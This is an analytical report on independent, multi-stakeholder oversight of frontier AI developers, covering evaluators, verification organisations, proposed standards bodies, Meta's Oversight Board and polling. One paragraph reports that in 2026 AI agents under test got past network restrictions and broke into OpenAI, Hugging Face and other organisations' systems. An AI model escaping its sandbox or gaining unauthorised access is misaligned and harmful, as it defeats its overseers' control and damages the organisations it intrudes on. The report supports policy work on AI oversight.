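# Multi-stakeholder oversight of foundation models by independent non-commercial organisations

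## What multi-stakeholder oversight of foundation models means

In multi-stakeholder oversight of foundation models, an outside body checks the companies that build general-purpose AI, and several kinds of interested party (companies, researchers, civil society groups, governments) share in its decisions. Under many proposals, the body should also be independent of the companies it checks and non-commercial, meaning that it has no owners that it pays profits to. The organisations doing this kind of work in late 2026 meet some of these conditions but not others.

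### Models, developers and deployers

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in 2021, while European Union law uses the term "general-purpose AI model".

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable of these models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include companies whose models perform no more than a year behind the best in existence, as well as companies that substantially extend someone else's model. A deployer is an organisation that uses or builds on a model made by someone else, such as a hospital that uses one to summarise patient notes or a start-up that sells a tutoring program built on one.

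This division of labour explains why one model's faults reach so many uses. A deployer usually rents the model over the internet. It can write instructions for the model, add filters and sometimes train it a little further, but it seldom sees the training data and usually cannot alter the underlying network. If the model gives worse answers to people who write in a regional dialect, or drops its refusals when a user phrases a request in a certain way, the tutor, the hospital tool and thousands of other products all have the same weakness, and none of their makers can fix it in the model itself. An update from the developer can introduce a new fault just as widely.

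Brundage and colleagues conclude that checks belong "upstream", with the developer, because a repair there improves everything built on the model. They add that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has audited the underlying model. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, focus instead on how a model is used. They point out that the same model may draft emails and screen job applicants, that perhaps only the screening needs an outside check, and that a finding about one use should not automatically carry over to another. The two positions can be reconciled. A model's faults carry over into the products built on it, but the harm they cause depends on how those products are used, so an overseer that looks only at the developer or only at the deployer will miss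 part of the problem.

### Evaluation, audit, oversight and regulation

People in the field often use these words interchangeably, a habit Bogen (2025) criticises in *Assessing AI*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. It helps to ask who carries out each activity, on what evidence and with what power, for example when a model might be able to break into computer networks.

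An evaluation measures a model, using its behaviour in a test as evidence. For example, an evaluator might give the model a few hundred hacking problems and count how many it solves. Anyone with access to the model can do this, including the developer's own staff. The evaluator's only power comes from the attention the result attracts.

In an audit, a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. To test a developer's claim that its safeguards stop attackers, an auditor might read the internal test logs, interview engineers and check that the safeguards are running in the product customers use. The auditor's power is to give or withhold an opinion. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" to cover both evaluation and verification, which is the narrower task of checking whether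 a particular claim is true. When an outside organisation does any of this, it is a third-party assessment.

An overseer checks a developer's conduct from outside and must be able to act on what it finds, for example by withdrawing a certificate, reporting to a regulator or, at the strongest, halting a release. It may run its own tests or rely on other people's audits. Regulation, by contrast, is done by the state, which sets binding rules, can compel evidence and can punish.

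Much of what companies called oversight in 2026 was assessment in this sense. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. They observe that outside evaluators have only the ability to check, so they can inspect and warn. Kalkar and colleagues would largely keep this arrangement, with assessors providing evidence and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers deciding what follows. That division of powers is defensible, but it produces oversight only if at least one of those decision-makers acts on the findings.

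Two newer terms fall between these categories. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a body that a government licenses or designates to check whether an AI system meets set criteria. It may be a business or a charity. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has ongoing access inside a developer, similar to that of its staff.

### Multi-stakeholder, non-commercial, independent

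Oversight is "multi-stakeholder" when two or more kinds of party share decisions. Being consulted is not enough. A group made up only of companies is a trade association, and one made up only of governments is an intergovernmental body. The International Labour Organization, in which governments, employers and workers all vote, is an old example of the mixed kind. For foundation models, the mix would normally include community bodies such as patients' groups, unions and Indigenous councils, which speak for people affected by a system. No accepted rule determines who counts as a stakeholder, and founders quite often choose a person first and decide afterwards which group that person represents.

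A non-commercial organisation, such as a charity, university institute, foundation or community association, does not distribute profit. The term applies regardless of where the organisation's income comes from.

"Independent", the hardest of the three terms, means that the overseen company does not control the oversight body's money, staff, scope, access, conclusions or publication. A company may control some of these but not others, which is why Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree. At the low end, a company assesses itself. In the middle, a reasonably disinterested outsider verifies particular properties or practices. At the high end, an impartial outsider chooses what to ask and how to describe the findings.

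An oversight body can be multi-stakeholder, independent or non-commercial without being all three. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms, has no shareholders, but Kalkar and colleagues describe it as wholly reliant on Meta to keep funding its trust. Conversely, a commercial auditor with two hundred clients can risk offending one of them. But Accenture, the consultancy that Anthropic chose in September 2026 as its first embedded evaluator, also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to large organisations, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A body can also include every kind of stakeholder and still follow industry's lead. In 2021 the G7 governments endorsed "industry-led, inclusive multi-stakeholder approaches" to technical standards.

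A claim of independence also has to specify whom the evaluator is independent from. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of assessment groups, has a standard called AEF-1, under which an evaluator affirms that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the clause covers control by the company under test but not by its rivals. His example is Goodfire, a company in which Anthropic invested in 2025 and which became an embedded assessor at OpenAI in November 2026. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but the clause would not prevent Goodfire from assessing OpenAI if Anthropic did.

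Capture is a slower danger, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests, or adopt the outlook, of those it oversees. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, charges that many of the Forum's twelve members share donors and former staff with the AI industry and with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put much of its money into AI risk. He documents these ties but does not show that they affected a result. The perception of bias still matters, and it is not limited to critics of industry. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that Trump administration officials had distrusted the most likely assessors because of their ideological leanings.

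### Three bodies measured against the definitions

Model Evaluation and Threat Research, or METR, is a research charity in Berkeley, California, that tests what models can do. It is non-commercial but, as a research group, not multi-stakeholder in any useful sense. It has a good deal of independence over money and conclusions, less over publication, and very little over access. Donations fund METR, and it takes no fee from the companies whose models it tests, but they supply access and free use of their models, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* explains. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to keep relations "cordial". When it assessed the pace of research at Anthropic in autumn 2026, Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. One of the evaluators was also discussing a job with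 Anthropic at the time, according to Bak-Coleman, but the answer on the form was "No" because the AEF-1 question covers only simultaneous employment.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop shared safety practices, and it is the nearest thing frontier developers have to their own standards body. In a technical report on third-party assessment, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how its member firms use outside assessors "where appropriate" to complement their internal teams. This information is useful, and probably nobody else could have collected it. But although the Forum is a non-profit, its members are the companies in need of oversight, so it is neither independent nor multi-stakeholder.

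The third case is a government institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. CAISI is non-commercial and no developer owns it, so it can be independent of the companies. It is not independent of the government. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick assigned it in June 2025 to develop security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards, and a later secretary could give it a different job. NIST also says that CAISI's work with foreign partners should "reflect American values", which is a natural aim for a national agency but makes it harder for CAISI to represent users in places such as Nairobi or Jakarta. Outsiders have no share in its decisions.

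### How the idea developed

- September 2016. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that went on to bring in civil society and academic members.
- 2023. A run of proposals for outside checks appeared as chatbots spread. Mökander, Schuett, Kirk and Floridi suggested separate audits of the company, the model and its applications, while OpenAI's leaders floated an international agency with powers of inspection.
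- March 2024. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue or ban outsiders who test models in good faith. Speakers at a workshop that October repeated the demand, as Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) relates.
- December 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The research non-profit Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.
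- January 2026. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that argues for outside audits of frontier developers.
- April to September 2026. Virginia, Connecticut, Illinois and California passed laws on outside verification or auditing of AI. Of these, Kalkar and colleagues list only the Illinois law as obliging large developers to undergo audits, from 2028.
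- September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators, and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump.

AVERI has some of the same ties to industry as similar organisations. When The Decoder published *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target. Its donors included the AI Underwriting Company, which has a business interest in AI insurance, as well as employees of leading AI companies. Brundage presents the employees' gifts as a sign that insiders want more accountability, and they may well be. An employee's gift gives the employer no control, but a sceptic will still want to know how much of the budget comes from people who hold shares in these companies.

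The September pledges followed incidents in which models under test broke into outside systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its test transcripts and eventually identified four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

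On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and promised evaluators permanent, employee-level access; Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what signatories thought such access would need to be credible, including that the evaluator have no other significant business with the company. In the White House accord of 29 September, the companies undertook to work with an "independent external auditor", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A president and six executives signed the accord, so it was multi-stakeholder only in the minimal sense of having two kinds of party. No researcher, union or patients' group signed, and Eastland notes that the document carries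 no legal weight.

### The tasks in setting up a body

Building sturdier oversight involves a series of decisions, and the early ones constrain the later ones. The founders first have to decide whether a new body is needed, given what regulators and existing assessors already do. If it is, they must choose its legal form, and then who has a seat and how votes count. Involving affected communities takes more than offering them a seat, because people also need the time, money and information to fill it. The founders also have to fund the work without depending on the companies, perhaps through a pooled fund. In such a fund, an administrator collects money from many companies and pays the assessors, so that no company pays its own. The founders must then agree with developers on access and the right to publish, carry out assessments that others can rely on, and ensure that the findings have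 consequences. The feasibility of such oversight depends on whether one organisation can do all of this at once while developers are still largely free to refuse.

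## Deciding whether such a body is needed

Before choosing a legal form or inviting anyone to join, founders have to decide whether to build anything at all. A weak overseer can be worse than none, because it lets everyone else assume that somebody is watching. Supporters seldom set out the whole argument for a new body in one place, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Developers cannot be relied on to judge their own models when release brings revenue.
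2. The people who live with a model's effects have knowledge and interests that technical staff lack.
3. Governments acting alone are too slow, too short of expertise or too confined by borders.
4. Commercial assessors that the developer chooses and pays inherit its conflict of interest.
5. So a non-commercial body with several constituencies should have a share in oversight.

In the conclusion, a "share in oversight" could mean supplementing a regulator that already has legal powers, standing in until a government creates one, or replacing government regulation altogether. The premises do not all support the same role.

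### Developers as judges of their own models

A developer starts to earn back a model's cost when it releases the model, and a finding that the model is unsafe delays that income. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the developer also largely decides what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results. Developers also try to influence which risks count. Under a draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October 2026, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A model that misjudged benefit claims for years might never reach that threshold.

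None of this proves that developers act in bad faith. They suffer when their models fail in public, and Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins by searching its own transcripts. The premise requires only the weaker claim that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer's judgement is honest or merely convenient.

Independent oversight is difficult because outsiders know less about a model than its developer does. The developer's engineers have the training data, the logs and months of experience with the model, while a visiting team may have a couple of weeks. But developers create part of this gap themselves by limiting what assessors see and how long they have. Kalkar and colleagues also draw on a 1983 analysis by the economist Steven Shavell, who argued that people engaged in a risky activity usually know most about its dangers but may spend too little on understanding or reducing them.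 On that view, the developer's knowledge justifies making it hand over evidence but is a poor reason to let it judge its own model. The developer also cannot observe what happens after a hospital or a benefits office adopts the model. Only that organisation can, and often nobody records it.

This reply depends heavily on access. An outsider who sees only what the developer selects is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", a phrase Kalkar and colleagues quote from a 2026 report for Virginia's legislature. Even with full access, the conflict of interest shows only that someone outside the company should check, and a government regulator would do at least as well as a charity.

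### What affected people know and want

*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) describes AI governance as an "expertocracy", in which technical experts have influence and everyone else is consulted only symbolically. Sahoo and Chhawacharia list seven kinds of contributor, including engineers, academics, companies, elected representatives and affected communities, and argue that none can substitute for another. They say that affected communities have experience of harms that audits and simulations cannot capture.

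They argue this from theory and do not test it, but plausible cases are easy to find. Gabriella Waters, a co-author of the Kalkar paper, has proposed that disabled people join the teams that probe AI systems for faults, and that testing take place in homes and workplaces. A sighted engineer can confirm that a screen reader pronounces a chatbot's answers but miss that a long table stops making sense when read out cell by cell.

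A developer could get this kind of knowledge without sharing power, for example by paying blind testers. The argument for giving stakeholders a share in decisions rests instead on their conflicting interests. Suppose a developer considers making its model refuse more medical questions. This would protect users who might act on a bad answer but hurt users who have no doctor to ask. More testing would show how large each group is, but not how to weigh one group's interests against the other's. Sahoo and Chhawacharia therefore want involvement to grow with the stakes: consultation for low-risk uses, citizen panels for medium-risk ones, and for high-risk uses "binding co-governance", in which stakeholder groups can veto decisions.

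But voters do not choose charity directors or community organisers, and an elected legislature already exists to trade one group's interests against another's. Sahoo and Chhawacharia concede that it is unclear how to identify community representatives and establish their legitimacy.

The best answer is to narrow the body's job. In the scheme that Fathom, an American group, promotes for independent verification organisations, a government authorises and supervises the verifiers. Kalkar and colleagues add that verifiers should not decide for themselves which risks call for regulation. This leaves the big trade-offs to elected officials but gives up the vetoes that Sahoo and Chhawacharia want. The objection is weaker across borders. A user in São Paulo has no vote in Sacramento or Washington, so even an unelected seat on an international body would give that user more of a voice than any American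 legislature does. The argument from affected people therefore supports a supplement to government for citizens of the developer's own country, while for everyone else it comes closer to supporting a substitute for government.

### Whether governments can do it alone

A state that plans its own certification scheme can run into federal opposition, as Virginia did. Cliff Hayes, who chairs the technology committee in the state's House of Delegates, had a bill to certify trusted AI providers. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against a patchwork of state AI rules. Radio IQ's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026) reports that Hayes then turned his bill into a study because, he said, the order put $1.48 billion of the state's broadband money at risk. The study passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other. The Virginia General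 Assembly told its technology commission to examine what other states do, what a verification scheme would cost and whether a state agency could run the licensing.

In October 2026, research staff for Virginia's legislature reported that the office that drafts the state's bills has "limited technology law expertise", according to Radio IQ's *Delegate* (2026).

In a press release welcoming the Virginia study, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said that "government alone cannot keep up with the pace of AI development" (Fathom, 2026). The Virginia record is shaky evidence for this general claim. The federal government stopped Hayes, and it would also have stopped a non-profit that needed state backing. The same research staff suggested hiring outside lawyers to supply the missing expertise, and a shortage that money can fix is a weak reason to found a new institution.

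New York is spending money to build its capacity to test AI models. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched a state testing programme at Binghamton University, a public institution, with more than 80 scientists and the computing power of a $500 million public-private partnership. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the researchers may be able to study only what companies disclose publicly. A state law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks from January 2027 and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, but it will not give the programme access to unreleased models. Outside evaluators who have an agreement with a developer can sometimes see more. The premise that governments lack the capacity to test models is therefore defensible only for the present. Many do not yet have the staff or the access, but some could acquire both.

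A regulator's power stops at its country's border, but this helps the case for non-profits less than their supporters suppose, because a non-profit has no legal power in any country. An international non-profit can run one set of tests and give the results to several regulators, which would spare smaller countries from building their own laboratories. Taken together, the weaknesses of government justify having a non-profit stand in, but less so as governments catch up.

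### The comparison with the Food and Drug Administration

Sceptics of multi-stakeholder bodies can point to a regulator with far more power, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company generally cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. The company runs the trials and has to prove that the drug is safe and effective. FDA staff review the evidence and can refuse approval, ask for another trial or inspect the factory. Since 1992, fees from drug companies have helped to pay for these reviews. A company that withholds evidence gets no approval, and it cannot apply to a more lenient regulator for permission to sell the drug in the United States.

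Under California's verification law of September 2026, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, an organisation can earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to hire it. Fathom's scheme is also voluntary. Companies that pass receive a seal of approval and evidence that they can use in court. These rewards may attract careful developers, but they will do little about a developer that expects to fail. The FDA model is clearly better for stopping a dangerous release.

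One reply from supporters of a new body is that the United States has no such agency for foundation models and that Congress has been considering a different arrangement. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by verification organisations that the Department of Commerce licenses. A draft that two members of Congress released in June also relies on licensed outsiders. This is a fair point about timing, but it does not show that the arrangement is better.

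Another reply is that models differ from drugs in ways that would make an AI approval agency's work difficult, but a charity running the same tests would face the same difficulty, so this is not a reason to prefer the charity. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, and the FDA expects companies to show that their laboratory methods suit their purpose. Developers, however, replace their models often, and customers use them in ways nobody listed in advance. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a fresh review when a developer updates a model, and want evaluators to say so when no reliable method exists.

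Powerful regulators need oversight too. The FDA takes advice from outside panels, which can include patients and consumers, but it doesn't have to follow it. In November 2020, no member of one panel voted that the main trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was good evidence that it worked. The agency approved the drug the following June, and three members of the panel resigned. Because the panel had voted in public, the public could see that the agency had overruled it. By advising an AI regulator in public, an outside body could likewise let people see when the regulator rejected its advice. This comparison supports having such a body alongside a regulator, but not in place of one.

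### Assessors that developers pay

If developers can choose their assessors, an assessor that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, expect such firms to present results in a "favorable light rather than the most accurate" one. Credit-rating agencies paid by the banks whose securities they rated failed in much the same way before the 2008 financial crisis.

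However, this argument is about who chooses and pays the auditor, and has little to do with profit. A charity that depended on a developer's fees would face the same temptation as a firm, and a firm would largely avoid it if an administrator assigned it and paid it from a pooled fund. Illinois law seems to reflect this view, since it requires auditors to be competent and "financially independent" of the developers. The conflict of interest is therefore a reason to separate payment from choice. Using a non-commercial body would be a small further step, but the argument doesn't require it.

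A non-profit overseer has no owners pressing it to grow, and perhaps less reason to sell a developer advice on repairing the faults it has just found, a practice Kalkar and colleagues would forbid. But it still has salaries to pay and donors who may influence its work. A foundation that worries mainly about extinction, or mainly about discrimination, can shape what a grantee looks for without giving any instructions, and evaluators who already share an outlook may not notice.

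The standard safeguard is to make evaluators write down their question and methods before testing begins and keep a record linking each finding to its evidence. Kalkar and colleagues recommend both, reasoning that neutral people may have views as long as those views do not determine the result in advance. These rules protect the choice of question less well than the answer, because that choice comes before the plan. Having several constituencies helps more with the choice, since a trade unionist and a security researcher are unlikely to pick the same first test, and each will want to know why the other's matters.

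### What the public says it wants

Polls are relevant to the worry that unelected groups would be imposing oversight the public had not asked for, but they cannot show who would oversee AI well.

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent of the Americans surveyed supported requiring companies that develop AI to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development, and 9 per cent opposed it. The sample was 1,202 adults, interviewed from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. The question is worded better than most because it mentions the possible slowdown, but it doesn't specify who would write or check the standards. The interviews also followed warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised support.

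Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* draws on a national survey and focus groups. Fathom found that 67 per cent of Americans had a positive impression of the IVO framework and 17 per cent a negative one, and that 56 per cent trusted "independent subject matter experts" to develop guardrails. These findings call for caution because Fathom campaigns for IVOs, and few respondents can have known what one was until somebody described it to them. A good impression of an unfamiliar idea also does not show that people would prefer it to a regulator.

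Voters seem to prefer mandatory AI rules when they have to choose. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters (margin of error 4.2 points) to pick between policies for advanced AI. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), says that mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative. That result is awkward for a voluntary scheme like Fathom's. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* describes similarly strong support for a new federal agency among voters in political battlegrounds.

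The public appears to see independent review and state power as compatible. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89 per cent backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 per cent backed federal authority to block a risky one. If everyone answered both questions, at least 69 per cent must have wanted both. Americans surveyed for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of technology companies when asked who should determine its development. However, Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach but agreed little on who should regulate.

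These results are good evidence that people want outside checks with some power of enforcement, but little evidence that they want multi-stakeholder oversight, since the questions were about experts, scientists and government. To test that, a pollster would have to ask whether patients' groups or unions should have a vote.

### From the premises to a share in oversight

The survey most relevant to whether IVOs are needed comes from the Virginia study, in a 2026 report that Alaina Smith, Jasmine McKenzie and Maurice Jones wrote for the state's technology commission through a centre at Virginia State University. According to Kalkar and colleagues, respondents thought IVOs useful mainly where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse" or where existing oversight fell short. For catching real harms, they rated a hybrid of IVOs and other mechanisms "at least as favorably" as IVOs alone. They ranked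 technical expertise as the most important condition of credible verification.

This is weak evidence. "At least as favorably" could mean equally favorably. Kalkar and colleagues do not say in their summary how many people responded or who they were, and the respondents were judging a kind of body that hardly anyone had yet seen at work. The two sources are also not independent, because Waters was the first director of the centre behind the survey, according to Virginia State University's *Center for Responsible AI (CRAI)*. The most we can conclude is that the survey does not support replacing other oversight with IVOs.

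The larger gap in the argument is the assumption that one organisation should meet all three requirements: somebody outside the company should check the model, affected people should have a say, and the developer should not pick its own assessor. A public laboratory could check the model, a regulator with a mixed board could give affected people a say, and a fund administrator could pick the assessor. A new body makes sense for whichever of these jobs nobody is doing. In Illinois, for example, the audits due from 2028 concern catastrophic risk, so a non-profit there would add more by looking at everyday harms such as unfair screening of job applicants.

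Sharing power among several parties also takes time. Sahoo and Chhawacharia allow two years for pilot projects, two more for mandatory rules on high-risk uses and another two for community oversight boards. The FRONTIER AI Act's timetable would produce twelve rounds of assessment over the same six years. Sahoo and Chhawacharia also admit that deliberation may demand more resources than an organisation has.

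Founders can reduce the delay by keeping the constituencies out of individual tests. A mixed board could decide once a year which harms to look for and what counts as a failure, and leave the staff to apply those decisions within days. But this works only if the body has no veto over releases. If each constituency has to approve every new model, the delay remains, and whether it is a fault depends on how dangerous the models are.

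If a country already has a capable regulator, campaigners would probably do better to ask for seats within it than to start a separate organisation. If no such regulator exists, a temporary substitute is easier to justify, provided that its founders write down at the start what it will hand over once a regulator is created. After the organisation has acquired staff, an office and a reputation, its directors will have reasons to delay the handover.

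## Choosing the form of the institution

Once founders know which job nobody is doing, they can choose a form that fits it. Five designs had serious backers in late 2026: a market of licensed verifiers, a single authority founded by developers, a board endowed by one company, an international agency, and a small foundation that only judges what developers say about their own controls. For each, founders need to know what it does, who governs it, what it can make a developer do and how far it has got, though only the endowed board has much of a track record.

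### Many verifiers under a designating body

Suppose a company sells schools a tutoring program built on a frontier model. In the system Kalkar and colleagues propose, lawmakers first set the criteria for which uses of AI need an outside evaluation, and a standards body specifies what the evaluation must cover. A designating body decides which IVOs are competent to evaluate AI in education. An IVO could be anything from a large firm to a single consultant. A committee then assigns one of the approved IVOs to the tutoring program, and a fund that companies must contribute to pays for the evaluation. The IVO sends its full report to the company and the designating body, while schools, teachers and parents get versions without the trade secrets.

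Four principles divide the work:

- *Findings are evidence, not verdicts.* The IVO may report that the tutor teaches fractions badly, but the school authority decides whether to keep using it.
- *Those who set rules do not apply them.* Lawmakers and standards bodies carry out no evaluations.
- *Those who apply rules do not police themselves.* The designating body reviews the IVOs' work, and separate bodies certify individual evaluators.
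- *Those who pay for evaluations do not control them.* A company cannot pick its evaluator, suppress a finding or make payment depend on the result.

Overseeing the verifiers requires the most administration. The designating body would check a random sample of evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and any that drew a credible complaint. An IVO that reached an unsupported conclusion would have to redo the work at its own expense, and one that kept failing could lose its designation. Each designation would cover one category of work, so an IVO approved to evaluate AI classroom tutors could not test a model's hacking skills under the same designation. An IVO has no power to make a company hand over evidence. If a company refused, an arbitration authority would make a binding ruling, but a company that had not agreed to arbitration would be bound only if a law required it.

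Much therefore depends on the designating body. It decides who may evaluate, judges whether an IVO's requests for information are proportionate, receives every full report and reviews the quality of the work. It also houses the administrator that chooses and pays the evaluators, though under separate governance. A developer that wanted lenient oversight would have an obvious reason to try to influence this body. Yet Kalkar and colleagues say little about who should sit on its board. They would accept either a government agency or a non-profit in this role, and give the example of ABET, an American non-profit that accredits engineering degrees.

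The principles separate functions without dividing power among stakeholders. Kalkar and colleagues list fifteen kinds of participant, and communities and the public become involved only after an evaluation, when they receive a public statement and aggregated findings. Disabled people or local residents might join an evaluation team for their expertise, but they would have no vote on what IVOs look for. The system would become multi-stakeholder if several constituencies had seats on the designating body, which the design neither requires nor rules out.

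All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and each also works for either Humane Intelligence or Civitaas Insights, both of which do evaluation work. Organisations like these could win contracts under a mandatory scheme, and the market would be larger if the scheme covered everyday uses of AI as well as frontier models, as the authors recommend. This is a reason to check their argument, but I don't think it is a reason to reject it, because pupils who use an AI tutor do need someone to evaluate it.

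California has passed a law to designate IVOs, and Connecticut has passed one to pilot them. But most of the supporting bodies, including the fund administrator and the institutions that would validate test methods, either do not exist or have no mandate for this work.

### The developers' own authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). A brokerage firm that wants to sell shares to the public generally has to join. FINRA can then inspect it, fine it or expel it,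 and the firm can appeal to the SEC.

Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Once the tests had proved reliable, a developer would have to pass them before deploying a frontier model in the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Independent members would hold a majority on the board, but the body would still depend on the industry, because the leading developers would pay for it and, SiliconANGLE adds, private companies would supply most of the computing power and technical staff.

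On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would set up a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. OpenAI had said on 15 September that it was working on such a body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* attributes the failure to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. By early December the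 companies had not announced a launch.

Without government backing, the Authority would lack most of what makes FINRA effective. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) points out that the law explicitly allows the SEC to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. Congress has given no agency the same power over AI developers. A stockbroker that FINRA expels loses its business, whereas a developer could leave the Authority and keep selling its models.

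The Authority could still do useful work. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists its planned functions: supporting outside tests before release, writing guidelines for reporting incidents, spelling out what developers' voluntary promises mean in practice and setting qualifications for auditors. The founders disagree about whether it should also test models itself, since some think CAISI lacks the resources to do so thoroughly. The auditor qualifications may matter most. Illinois has not named anyone to certify the auditors its law will require, and an industry list of qualifications could become the standard because no other exists.

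Nothing reported so far gives civil society a seat. The people being considered for chief executive and chair include two former White House officials, a former secretary of state and a venture capitalist. The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. 李 cautions that the founders had not yet approached some of the candidates. None of the candidates represents users, workers or patients. Barnes would also advise the developers' own authority while her charity assessed their models.

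李 reports that the founders do not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers (those who publish models for anyone to download) in the first round of assessments. This would leave capable models unchecked, but including those developers would let three companies set the terms for their competitors. American competition law makes the choice harder. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption so that developers can coordinate on safety, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has replied that he is "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A board with a genuine majority of outsiders would ease both worries, so it is odd that the reported plans contain so little about one.

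### A board that one company endows

Meta's Oversight Board is the best evidence of how much control a technology company will give up voluntarily. Users who disagree with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up can appeal to the Board after going through Meta's own process. The Board takes a small share of these cases, weighs each against Meta's rules and international human rights law, and publishes its reasons. Meta must follow the Board's decision on the post unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but may reject.

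To protect the Board from retaliation, Meta put the Board's funding into an irrevocable trust. Kalkar and colleagues give the initial sum as $130 million over six years. Meta promised another $150 million in 2022 and announced further funding in May 2026. A company owned by the trust holds the members' contracts and can end one only with the consent of the trustees, who serve fixed terms, so Meta cannot dismiss a member over an unwelcome ruling. Meta had more influence at the start, when it appointed the first trustees and chose the four co-chairs. Meta and the co-chairs then chose the other founding members together.

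Meta cannot claw this money back, but the irrevocable gift does not oblige it to refill the trust.

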